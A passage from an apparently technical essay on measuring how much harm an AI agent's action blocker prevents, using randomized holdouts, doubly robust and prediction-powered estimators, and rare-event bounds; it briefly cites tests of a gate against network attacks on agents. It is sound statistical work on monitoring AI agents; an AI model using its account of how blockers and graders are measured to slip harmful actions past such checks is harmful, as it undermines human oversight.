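A cap does help when very large weights belong to a group that can contribute only a little harm. If 25 of the 50 extra actions that pass at one in 10,000 are harmful, they raise the standard error from 314 to 590, because about once in 400 months one of them passes and adds 10,000 to the estimate. A cap of 100 reduces the total error to 315 and makes the average estimate too low by only 25 out of 1,425. The operator can tell that the cap is worthwhile without knowing how many of the 50 actions are harmful, because they can contribute at most 50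 harms.

Dropping the heavily weighted actions is usually worse than capping them. For the invented service, it would leave only the 500 borderline harms. Ma and Wang warn that dropping observations without correcting the bias can invalidate the usual confidence intervals even in large samples. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (Chaudhuri and Hill, 2024) reviews several such methods and cites simulations in which capping did better than dropping. It proposes removing only a few of the largest weighted outcomes and using the pattern of the other large ones to estimate what was lost. That works well in the paper's simulations, where the weighted outcomes vary continuously. It would help little here, because the largest weighted outcomes are all harmful clear passes with a weight of exactly 100, so there is no pattern to extrapolate.

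A cap can also create false trends. If an update to the blocker's scoring moved 100 harmful actions from the clear group to the borderline one, the true total would stay at 1,400, but the estimate with a cap of 50 would rise from 950 to 1,000. An operator who uses a cap should choose it before seeing the results, and publish the clipped estimate together with the unclipped one and the number of flagged actions the cap affects. Gao and colleagues report unweighted figures as a second check, but in this service the unweighted estimate would be about 880 harms, which would seem to confirm the clipped 950 even though both are far below the true total.

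## Adding a model of harm: doubly robust estimation

Clipping makes the estimate less variable but biases it. A harm model can reduce the variability without adding bias. It predicts how much harm each flagged action would do if allowed, and the operator uses the actions let through to correct those predictions.

### Correcting the predictions

Let $m_i$ be the predicted harm from flagged action $i$, which for yes-or-no harm is a probability. The operator adds up the predictions for all $n$ flagged actions. For each passed action, the operator then subtracts the predicted harm from the actual harm and weights the difference by $1/e$:

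$$\hat{T}_{\text{DR}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i\,\left(Y_i(1) - m_i\right)}{e_i}.$$

This is the doubly robust estimator. Suppose the model correctly gives borderline actions a 10% chance of ordinary harm, but gives clear actions 30% when the truth is 45%. In an average month, the calculation is:

| | Borderline | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of predictions, all flagged actions | 500 | 600 | 1,100 |
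| Harms predicted among passed actions | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Harms found among passed actions | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Difference, weighted by $1/e$ | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |

The model's error cancels out on average. Since $D_i$ has mean $e_i$, the correction has mean $\sum (Y_i(1) - m_i)$, and adding this to $\sum m_i$ gives $\sum Y_i(1)$. A bad model can therefore make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, as long as the operator knows $e$ and the prediction for an action doesn't depend on whether it passed or what it then did.

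The name refers to a second kind of protection, which matters if the recorded $e$ is wrong. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proves that the bias is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the probability, averaged over cases, so it disappears if either error is zero. In the earlier example of a logging fault, where clear actions pass at twice their recorded rate of 1%, plain weighting estimates 1,800 harms in that group. The doubly robust estimate is 1,200 with the 30% model and 900, the true number, with a correct model. This protection isn't needed when the holdout's records are reliable, but it is a useful backup against logging faults.

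The general method, also called augmented inverse propensity weighting, comes from a 1994 paper by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao on regression with missing data. Dudík and colleagues applied it to contextual bandits, which are learners that observe only the result of the action they chose. They credit the formula itself to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman.

To get the harm prevented by the blocker as deployed, the operator subtracts from this gross total the harm done by passed actions and the harm that followed blocks, as before. Neither figure requires a model.

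### How much precision a model adds

If the predictions are fixed in advance and the draws are independent, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{T}_{\text{DR}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(Y_i(1) - m_i\right)^2 \, \frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

The only change from plain weighting is that the prediction error replaces the harm itself. The gain is easy to work out for yes-or-no harm if the model is calibrated, meaning that a share $p$ of the actions to which it gives probability $p$ really are harmful. The harmful ones have a squared error of $(1-p)^2$ and the others have $p^2$, so the average is

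$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Without a model, the average is $p$, so a calibrated prediction of $p$ removes a share $p$ of the variance from actions with that prediction. For example, a prediction of 90% removes 90% of their variance, and a prediction of 10% removes 10%.

The table shows what several models would do for the 1,400 ordinary harms.

| Harm model | Variance, borderline | Variance, clear | Standard error |
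|---|---|---|---|
| None ($m = 0$) | 9,500 | 89,100 | 314 |
| True group averages (10% and 45%) | 8,550 | 49,005 | 240 |
| 10%, and 30% for clear actions | 8,550 | 53,460 | 249 |
| 10%, and clear actions split into 1,000 at 90% and 1,000 at 0% | 8,550 | 8,910 | 132 |
| 10%, and 100% for clear actions | 8,550 | 108,900 | 343 |

Using group averages gives the same standard error, 240, as dividing by the summed weights within each group, because the two estimators are identical. When $m$ is the harm rate observed among a group's passed actions, the corrections in that group add up to zero. Estimating the clear group's rate from only about 20 passed actions adds some noise, so the actual standard error would be about 245.

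The large gain in the fourth row comes from the model's use of a feature that separates 1,000 actions with a 90% harm rate from 1,000 harmless ones. This invented model is very good, and a real one would probably give a figure between 132 and 240.

The 30% model is wrong by 15 percentage points, but it does almost as well as the true averages. If a model gives a whole group the same prediction $m$ and the true rate is $p$, the average squared error is $p(1-p) + (m-p)^2$. The model therefore beats having no model whenever $m$ is between 0 and $2p$. For the clear group, any prediction above 0 and below 90% helps.

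Dudík and colleagues found more modest gains. They estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from samples in which some users were more likely to appear than others. Adding a linear model of visits reduced the error by 13.6% on average, about as much as collecting a third more data would. They also tested the doubly robust estimate on nine classification data sets. Its error was lower than that of plain weighting on seven, the same on one and slightly higher on one.

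An operator can use a good model to let fewer actions through instead of making the estimate more precise. The 90%/0% model explains 82% of the variation in harm among clear actions, so it could match the precision of group averages with 18% as many passed actions. The pass-through probability for clear actions could fall from 1% to about 0.18%, and the number of harmful clear actions let through could fall from 9 a month to fewer than 2. However, the operator would then see fewer than four clear actions a month, which would make it hard to notice if the model stopped working.

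Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, study this tradeoff for platforms that rank language models by asking people to compare their answers. Predictions from an AI judge let them sample expensive human comparisons less often, cutting costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments without losing precision. They also prove that if people's preferences are partly unpredictable and the chance of sampling a comparison falls toward zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can have errors that shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The same reasoning applies to a blocker, so an imperfect harm model can reduce how many flagged actions are let through at random but cannot replace letting some through.

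### Why severe harm gains almost nothing

For the 7 severe harms among 7,000 flagged actions, a model that predicts the average rate of 0.1% for every action reduces the estimate's variance by only 0.1%. When a severe action passes, its prediction error is 0.999 instead of 1, so it moves the estimate almost as much as it would without the model.

In most months, the correction also removes the model's contribution. The predictions add up to 7. If no severe action passes, the correction subtracts about 7 (0.001 times the summed weights of about 7,000), and the estimate returns to roughly zero.

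A better model helps only if it can narrow the severe actions down to a small group. The table assumes that severe actions are let through 1% of the time and that the model is calibrated.

| Smallest group known to contain all 7 | Severe share of the group | Reduction in variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 26.3 |
| 700 | 1% | 1% | 26.2 |
| 77 | 9% | 9% | 25.1 |
| 14 | 50% | 50% | 18.6 |

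Even if the model picks out a group of 77 actions that contains all 7 severe ones, a hundredfold improvement on random selection, the standard error barely changes. Halving the variance requires a group in which half the actions are severe. That accuracy seems unlikely, because severe harm often depends on facts missing from the model's inputs, such as whether a deleted directory had a backup.

An uncalibrated model can easily make the estimate less precise than using no model. The grader described earlier, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would produce this group of 77. If the operator sets $m = 1$ for all 77 instead of the correct 9%, the 7 severe actions have no prediction error, but each of the 70 false alarms has an error of 1. If all 77 actions pass at a rate of 1%, the variance is ten times as high as with no model, and the standard error rises from 26 to 83. To discover that the right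 prediction was 9%, the operator would need to observe severe outcomes, which the holdout lacks.

### Confident predictions where almost nothing passes

The same problem is worse when $e$ is very small. Suppose 1,000 actions are flagged each month, each passes with probability one in 10,000, and the model gives each a 90% chance of ordinary harm although all of them are harmless. The predictions add 900 harms to the total. In 90% of months none of these actions pass, so nothing corrects the predictions and the estimate is 900 too high. The estimated standard error also leaves out their prediction errors in those months, so the error bars look normal. In most of the remaining months one action passes, which subtracts 9,000 and leaves the estimate 8,100 too low.

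These errors average to zero, as expected from the theory, but plain weighting would have made no error on this group, because harmless actions add nothing to its estimate whether they pass or not.

One partial safeguard is to multiply the predictions by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to minimize the estimated variance. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain weighting, and $\lambda = 1$ uses the predictions as they are. For the model that rated every clear action as certain to do harm, the best factor is 0.45, which turns its prediction into the true group average. Sargent and colleagues choose a separate factor for each pair of models they compare, so that poor predictions for one pair don't worsen the estimates for the others. In large samples, their overall variance is never higher than it would be without the judge. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) similarly guarantees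 that, in large samples, its method for adding AI predictions to an experiment does at least as well as the standard doubly robust estimator.

Neither guarantee helps much in a group where no actions have passed, because the operator has no data for estimating $\lambda$. In such a group, it is safer to set the predictions to zero or to keep $e$ high enough that some actions pass every month.

### Where the predictions can come from

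The easiest harm model to obtain is the blocker's own score, which the system already records. But a score of 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean that 62% of such actions would do harm, so the operator has to calibrate it by comparing scores with outcomes among the passed actions. Linear calibration fits a straight line from score to harm. Isotonic calibration fits a curve of any shape that never falls as the score rises. The operator should calibrate borderline and clear actions separately or weight each action by $1/e$, because clear actions are underrepresented in the holdout.

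van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how much this matters. They estimated how often people preferred a language model's answers, using 100 human judgments together with scores from public AI evaluators. With the raw scores, the mean squared error was 0.440. Ignoring the scores gave 0.0014, an error about 300 times smaller. Linear calibration removed the damage, but the calibrated scores then improved on the human judgments alone by only 2.4%. In a second benchmark, on whether answers were correct, the improvement was 9.8%.

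A badly scaled score can still contain useful information. In the same study, the share of mathematics answers that were correct rose from 8% in one evaluator's lowest score band to 92% in its highest. Yet its raw scores had a mean squared prediction error of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from guessing 0.5 every time. Calibrating the scores on 100 labels reduced the error to 0.20.

A language model can also serve as the harm model by reading each flagged action and estimating how likely it is to do harm. It can use information that the blocker doesn't, and grading 7,000 actions a month costs little. However, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that language models tend to give similar judgments across cases and to avoid extreme categories. Calibration can spread the scores out, but it can't separate actions that the model scored the same. Accuracy may also differ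 greatly between kinds of action. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement) across 21 aspects.

The grader should be given only what the system saved before the draw. If it were also given what happened afterward, it would predict harm almost perfectly for the passed actions and much less well for the blocked ones. The corrections would then be close to zero, so the grader's errors on blocked actions would remain in the estimate.

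People can grade blocked actions too, under the same restriction. An expert can check whether a surviving directory had a backup, but may not be able to check this for one that a passed action deleted, so both predictions should rely on the saved copy. Experts can grade a few hundred of the 7,000 actions, and the operator can train a model on their judgments to cover the rest.

These expert judgments can bias the estimate if the operator counts them as extra outcomes, but not if they are used only as the prediction $m$. Suppose experts grade a random 500 of the blocked clear actions and judge 60% harmful, when the true share is 45%. Pooling these judgments with the few real outcomes, from the 20 passed actions, gives an estimate of about 1,190 harms for the group, with a standard error of roughly 40, although the true number is 900. Using 60% as the prediction $m$ instead gives an average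 estimate of 900, with a standard error of 231, compared with 298 for plain weighting.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. When the probabilities are known, biased guesses about actions not taken leave the estimate unbiased if the analyst uses them only in the model, but bias it if they enter the weighted part. One of the paper's tests used OpenAI's o1 to guess what hospital patients' potassium levels would have been after different doses. Using 100 guesses only in the model gave the lowest error of any method compared. The methods that put the guesses in the weighted part had high errors, and adding more guesses didn't help.

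### Cross-fitting

If the operator trains or calibrates the harm model on the passed actions, its prediction for a passed action may depend on that action's own outcome, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In an extreme case, the model memorizes the outcomes of the 270 passed actions and predicts zero harm for everything else. Its prediction errors on the passed actions are then all zero, so there is no correction, and the estimate is just the 34 harms among the passed actions, with a standard error of zero.

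Cross-fitting solves this by predicting each action with a model trained on the others:

1. The operator divides the 7,000 flagged actions at random into, say, ten parts.
2. For each part, the operator trains a model on the passed actions in the other nine.
3. That model predicts harm for every action in the part it hasn't seen, passed or blocked.
4. The operator puts all the predictions into the doubly robust formula.

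The memorizing model would now predict zero for every action, so the estimate would be the plain weighted one, which averages 1,400. Actions that share a random draw, such as those in one task, must go into the same part, because otherwise the outcome of one could reveal whether another passed. Calibration counts as training, and so does choosing a grader's prompt by testing it on passed actions.

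An operator could instead predict the harm from each action with a model trained only on earlier ones. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) builds its outcome model this way. *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters* (2026) shows that an estimator using such a model is unbiased at every step when the probabilities are known. Training on earlier actions suits a service that runs continuously, because last month's model can predict the harm from this month's actions. Waudby-Smith and colleagues narrow their confidence sequences by replacing plain weighted outcomes with doubly robust terms.

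Cross-fitting doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. Van der Laan and van der Laan simulated samples with as few as 20 labeled cases, which is how many clear actions the service passed. At that size, 95% intervals based on isotonic calibration contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each case out of its own calibration raised this to between 90% and 93%, but the intervals were wider and the estimates had larger errors. With 20 cases, linear calibration or group averages are probably better than a flexible curve.

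The gamma intervals recommended for plain weighting don't apply here, because they require every passed action to add zero or more to the estimate, and in the doubly robust formula a harmless passed action subtracts $m/e$. If the model is a set of group averages, the operator can still use an exact interval for each group. With a more detailed model, the operator would usually use a normal interval, which needs more harmful passes than the clear group provides in a month.

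### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It combines a small set of labeled cases with a model's predictions for a much larger unlabeled set. In a holdout, the passed actions are the labeled cases and the blocked actions are the unlabeled ones. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that prediction-powered inference is a special case of the 1994 estimator. The original version averages predictions over the unlabeled cases only, which is equivalent to dividing every prediction by the unlabeled share. When 1% to 5% of actions pass, this increases the predictions by about 1% to 5% and makes little difference.

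Later versions of PPI use steps already described. PPI++ chooses the factor $\lambda$ from the data, and cross-PPI uses cross-fitting. The official software limits $\lambda$, and in van der Laan and van der Laan's benchmarks, removing the limit reduced the error in 29 of 30 settings. The standard method assumes that every case had the same chance of being labeled, so an operator using this software should run it separately on the borderline and clear actions and add the two totals.

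Kim applies the same estimator to grading. A language model grades every case, people check a random sample, and the weighted differences between the human and model grades correct the model's grades. This would work for grading outcomes in the holdout and after blocks, where expert time is scarce. In Kim's example, the model explains 70% of the variation in human ratings, and 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 model grades are as precise as 200 human reviews alone.

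But more model grades can't make up for a weak model. If the model explains a share $R^2$ of the variation, the number of human reviews can't fall below $1 - R^2$ of the original number. In Kim's example with a target of 100 reviews, doubling the model grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews from 33 to 25 when $R^2$ is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when it is 0.1.

### Reporting the model's total without the correction

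The sum of the predictions is available on the day the actions are flagged, hardly varies from month to month and doesn't require letting anything through. But it is wrong by however much the model is wrong. With the 30% model, it would be 1,100 every month instead of 1,400, and more data of the same kind would not improve it.

In Dudík and colleagues' nine classification tests, the model alone misestimated the error rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, while the average error of the weighted and doubly robust estimates was less than one point. The model alone had a lower total error than plain weighting on the two smallest data sets, where weighting was very noisy. The doubly robust estimate was better than both. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), which also works from randomized data with known probabilities, rejects the model-only method because it brings back the dependence on a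 model that randomization had removed.

The problem is most serious when the harm model is the blocker's own score. If the scores are too high, the blocker stops more harmless actions and the scores also overstate the harm those actions would have caused, so the reported benefit grows as the blocker gets worse. Updating the score could also change the reported harm prevented even if the agents had not changed.

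The doubly robust formula isn't enough without a random draw. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that chooses which past fixes to show a coding agent. The system evaluates alternative choices with a doubly robust estimate, using a model based on its own scores. But the live system always shows its top-ranked fix, so the log contains no outcomes for the others, and the estimate of their value depends entirely on the model.

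An operator should therefore publish the model's total and the correction separately. The correction also tests the model, because it should average zero if the predictions add up to the right total. For the 30% model, it averages 300 a month with a standard error of 249, so one month of data wouldn't be enough to detect the fault. Over four months, the corrections would add up to about 1,200 with a standard error of about 500, which is good evidence that the model predicts too little harm.

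## How many actions must be let through to measure rare severe harm

A harm model barely improves an estimate of severe harm. The estimate's precision depends almost entirely on how many severe harms occur in the holdout, which an operator can work out before starting the holdout.

### Precision depends on the number of harms

Suppose every flagged action has the same pass-through probability $e$, and $H$ of them would each do one unit of harm if allowed. The plain weighted estimate has variance $H(1-e)/e$. Dividing its standard error by the true total gives

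$$\frac{1}{H}\sqrt{\frac{H(1-e)}{e}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{K}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $K = eH$ is the average number of harms let through. A standard error of 20% therefore takes about 25 harms, and 10% takes about 100. A larger $e$ or more traffic brings those harms sooner but doesn't reduce their number.

In the table, the invented service lets each flagged action through with a 1% probability. This results in an average of 14 ordinary harms and 0.07 severe ones a month.

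| Standard error, as a share of the total | Harms needed | Time for ordinary harm | Time for severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 9 days | 5 years |
| 27% | 14 | 1 month | 17 years |
| 20% | 25 | 8 weeks | 30 years |
| 10% | 100 | 7 months | 119 years |
| 5% | 400 | 2.4 years | 476 years |

An average over 30 years would be of little use because the agents and blockers would change during that time. Raising $e$ to 10% would shorten the measurement to three years, but 25 severe harms and about 5,000 ordinary ones would still happen. The flagged actions include 200 ordinary harms for every severe one, and a uniform draw lets both through at the same rate.

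Insurers do the same calculation to decide how many claims a group of customers needs before its own record is reliable. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, derives the number from the variance of the claim count divided by its mean. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, this ratio is 1, and insurers need about 1,537 claims for the count to fall within 5% of its expected value 95% of the time. The number rises if claims come in clusters and falls if each customer has a substantial chance of making exactly one claim.

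Both adjustments apply to a holdout. If harmful actions come in groups of three, and a single random draw decides whether all three run, a 20% error requires 75 harms instead of 25. If $e$ is as high as 25%, the factor $1-e$ reduces the 25 to about 19, but few operators would let a quarter of their flagged actions run.

Letting actions through with unequal probabilities also raises the number needed. If the harmful actions let through have weights $w$, the estimate is about as precise as one from $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ equally weighted harms. At the service's usual rates of 5% and 1%, an average month's 34 ordinary harms are equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted ones, so the standard error is 22% of the total instead of 17%.

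All these figures are for the gross total. If agents cause the same severe harm by another route after half of all refusals, the blocker prevents only half of that total, but the standard error stays about the same. The relative error therefore doubles, and estimating the harm prevented with a 20% error requires observing 100 severe harms.

### Easier questions need fewer harms

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark is the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate like that to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths and 8.8 billion miles. It takes 96 deaths rather than 25 because a 95% margin is about twice the standard error. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 400 years to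 drive that far. Showing only that the rate is no higher than the benchmark would take 275 million miles, or 12.5 years, if nobody died.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) tests a different criterion and finds that millions of miles are enough for California, the United States and China. Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because fatal crashes are so rare there.

The choice of question matters just as much for a blocker:

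| Question about severe harm | Harms let through, on average | Time at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Does the blocker prevent any? | 1 | 14 months |
| Would more than 2 a month happen without it? | 7 | 8 years |
| How many would happen, with a standard error of 20%? | 25 | 30 years |
| How many would happen, to within 20% at 95% confidence? | 96 | 114 years |

The first row is plausible because a severe harm from a passed action is fairly good evidence that the blocker prevents some severe harm, provided that no more than four severe harms have followed blocks by then. If refusing an action made no difference, every severe harm would have the same 1% chance of following a passed action, and the first to do so would be among the first five severe harms in the two groups combined only 4.9% of the time. This argument requires equally careful follow-up of both groups, and it gives almost no information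 about how much harm the blocker prevents. The wait for the first case also varies a lot, and one operator in ten would wait nearly three years.

The second row assumes that the true number is 7 a month, and gives the operator an 80% chance of reaching the right answer with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true number were 3, the operator would need far longer to distinguish it from 2.

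A large difference between two rates can be detected from few events. Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's own rate well, but even the top of the 95% interval, about 9, is far below 58. Waymo can make this comparison because police records provide a good estimate of the human rate. A blocker's operator has no such benchmark and must use the holdout to measure the rate without a blocker.

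### What it means to see no severe harm

If $H$ flagged actions would do severe harm, the chance that none of them are let through is $(1-e)^H$, or about $\exp(-eH)$. This falls to 5% when $eH$ is about 3. An operator who sees no severe harm can therefore be 95% confident that $H$ was below about $3/e$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| $e$ | 95% upper limit after seeing none |
|---|---|
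| 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

The limit is 300 even for a service with ten times as many flagged actions, although 300 is a smaller share of them. It applies to the whole period the holdout covered. If 1% of flagged actions are let through for a month and none causes severe harm, the limit is 300 severe harms in that month. If the same holds for a year, the limit is 300 in the year, or 25 a month. If actions have different probabilities of being let through, the lowest probability sets the limit, unless the operator can show that the group with that probability contains few severe actions.

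Clean years are also common when the blocker is preventing a lot. At 1%, the invented service would have one 43% of the time.

A count of zero can be misleading when few events were expected. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the published reduction relative to human drivers is 100%. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles for Waymo, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

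Tests of AI agents can also record no harmful events. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that checks approval records before an agent changes a computer network. The gate allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attacks, and they report an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. At that rate, 10,000 attacks would still produce 158 unsafe actions. The 240 attacks came from 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the outcome depended only on the scenario, there would be only 80 independent tests, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3.75%.

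A count of zero is also weaker evidence when the search for harm was less thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before interpreting a report of no events. If a grader detects a share $r$ of severe harms, the limit becomes $3/(er)$. If it detects one in five, the limit rises from 300 to 1,500.

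The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. "Up to 300" includes zero, so an operator shouldn't quote 300 as the harm the blocker prevents.

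Plans that depend on seeing no severe harm often fail. Suppose the operator lets through 1% of flagged actions and wants to show that there would be fewer than 20 severe harms a month without the blocker. This takes 15 months if none of the actions let through causes severe harm. If the true number is 7 a month, the chance of seeing none in 15 months is only 35%. One severe harm raises the upper limit on the total from 300 to about 470, so the operator would need 24 months. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for testing control software. Showing with 90% confidence that the software fails at most 5% of the time takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

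When a harm takes several steps, the risk implied by a record with no successes depends on whether a failed attempt undoes the agent's progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has failed all ten tests of each step in a dangerous four-step task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 further attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they show this for only 10 attempts. Agents that save files between attempts are probably closer to the second case.

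The rule of three also covers only the kinds of harm that the operator is looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit stays valid whenever the tester stops. The method builds on the classic estimate of this chance, which is the share of tests that revealed a kind of failure seen only once. If a 1% pass rate lets through 70 actions in a month, and 3 of them each do a kind of harm seen only once, the next action let through would have about a 4% chance of revealing a new kind. Neither the limit nor the estimate measures how severe the new harm would be.

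### When some harms are much worse than others

So far every harm has counted equally. To plan an estimate of total cost, let $c$ be the coefficient of variation of harm among the harmful actions, meaning the standard deviation divided by the average. The relative error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c^2}{K}}.$$

OpenActTexts derives the same factor for the total cost of insurance claims. With $c = 5$, reaching a 20% error requires 650 harms instead of 25. Observing that many would take nearly four years for the service's ordinary harm at 1%, and more than 770 years for severe harm.

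Suppose that 99% of severe harms cost \$10,000 each and the other 1% cost \$10 million each. The average is about \$110,000, and the \$10 million harms account for 91% of the total. Reducing the error to 20% requires observing about 2,070 harms. An operator who stopped at 25 would have a 78% chance of seeing only \$10,000 harms. In that case, the estimated average would be \$10,000, about one-eleventh of the true average, and the operator could not tell from the data that it was too low because every observed harm would have cost the same.

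Real costs may have a long tail, in which the chance of a harm larger than $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more very large harms. For the Pareto distribution that OpenActTexts uses in its examples, $1+c^2$ equals $2(\alpha-1)/(\alpha-2)$ when $\alpha$ is above 2:

| $\alpha$ | $1+c^2$ | Harms needed for a 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 150 |
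| 2.1 | 22 | 550 |
| 2 or less | Infinite | No finite number |

When $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite variance. We can still calculate $c$ from any month's data, but it doesn't converge as more data arrive, because sooner or later a new harm exceeds all the earlier ones by enough to push $c$ up again. The estimate still improves, but much more slowly. Halving the typical error usually takes four times as many harms, but it takes 8 times as many when $\alpha = 1.5$ and 64 times as many when $\alpha = 1.2$. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average either.

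A minimum $e$ limits the weights but has no effect on a long tail in the harm itself. In practice, losses have some ceiling, such as the value of the company, so the variance is finite, but the number of harms needed then depends mostly on how high that ceiling is.

The practical answer is to choose a lower ceiling. In the two-cost example, counting each harm only up to \$100,000 cuts the number needed from 2,070 to about 42. But the capped total leaves out 90% of the true cost, so the operator must state the ceiling and separately report the number of harms above it. That number has the same problem as any other count of very rare events, but at least readers can see it.

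### Deciding whether to run the holdout

An operator can do most of the planning on one page:

1. Guess a range for the number of flagged actions that would do harm, using past incidents, expert grading and sandbox tests.
2. Decide how many harms are acceptable as the price of the measurement.
3. Divide that number by the top of the range to get $e$.
4. Work out what the holdout could show at several points in the range.
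5. Decide whether any likely result would change what the operator does.

Suppose the operator of the invented service guesses that between 2 and 20 severe actions are flagged each month, and accepts an average of one severe harm a year. At 20 a month there would be 240 a year, so $e$ can be about 0.4%. Over three years, the possibilities are:

| Severe actions flagged per month | Severe harms let through, on average | Chance of seeing none |
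|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 36% |
| 20 | 2.9 | 6% |

Three years without severe harm among the actions let through would make a rate of 20 a month unlikely but would do little to distinguish 2 from 7. If the operator would keep the blocker at all three rates, there is no reason to let severe harm happen to learn which is right. The holdout might be useful if the operator would remove the blocker at any rate below 20.

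The precision of a severe-harm estimate depends mostly on how many severe harms the operator accepts. Accepting one gives a standard error of about 100%, and accepting four gives 50%. A better estimator or a faster service will hardly change this. By contrast, if the service lets through 0.4% of flagged actions, it allows 5.6 ordinary harms a month and reaches 25 in four and a half months. For this service, a holdout is probably worth running to measure ordinary harm, with any information about severe harm as a bonus.

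The limit in step 2 is an average, so the actual number of severe harms can exceed it. With one severe harm expected in a year, there is a 26% chance of two or more. The operator could stop the holdout after a set number of severe harms, but this can bias the estimate. If the holdout stops at the third severe harm and the operator divides three by the time elapsed, the estimated rate is 50% too high on average, because the holdout tends to stop just after an unlucky run. Dividing two by the time elapsed, instead of three, removes the bias.

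### Pooling results from several services

If ten services like the invented one each ran a 1% holdout, together they would let through 25 severe harms in three years, while one service alone would take 30 years. The total number of harms would be the same, but each service would let through only two or three.

Adding the ten estimates requires few assumptions. Each one is unbiased for its own service, so their sum is unbiased for all ten, even if the services are very different. The services need to use the same definition of severe harm and the same follow-up period, and to record the probabilities correctly.

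Applying the pooled average to one service is much riskier. If nine services have 2 severe actions a month and the tenth has 52, the average of 7 is too high for the nine and far too low for the tenth. Such differences are plausible. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios in their snapshot depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox setup. In Waymo's data, human drivers' rate of serious-injury crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

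Insurers handle this with credibility weighting, which combines a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. In the version that OpenActTexts calls Bühlmann credibility, the weight on the customer's own record depends on how much customers really differ and how noisy each record is. Suppose services average 84 severe actions a year, with a standard deviation of 42 between services. A one-year estimate at 1% has a standard error of about 91. The weight on a service's own result is then

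$$\frac{42^2}{42^2 + 91^2} \approx 0.18.$$

A service that saw no severe harm would estimate about 69 a year instead of 0, and one that saw a single case would estimate about 87 instead of 100. After five years, a service's own record would get about half the weight. These estimates are much steadier, but they depend on the figure of 42. Estimating that figure would take a lot of data from many services, because most of the observed differences between them would be due to chance.

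Companies may also be reluctant to share records of severe incidents. If only those with good results take part, the pooled estimate will be too low, however many services it covers.

### Near misses and simulated harm

The operator can also get more events by counting near misses, such as an agent deleting a database that happened to have a backup. Suppose the service's flagged actions include 70 near misses a month, ten for every severe harm. By letting 1% of flagged actions through, the operator would see 25 near misses in about three years, enough to estimate their number with a 20% error. If the operator reports near misses rather than severe harms, this estimate needs no further assumptions.

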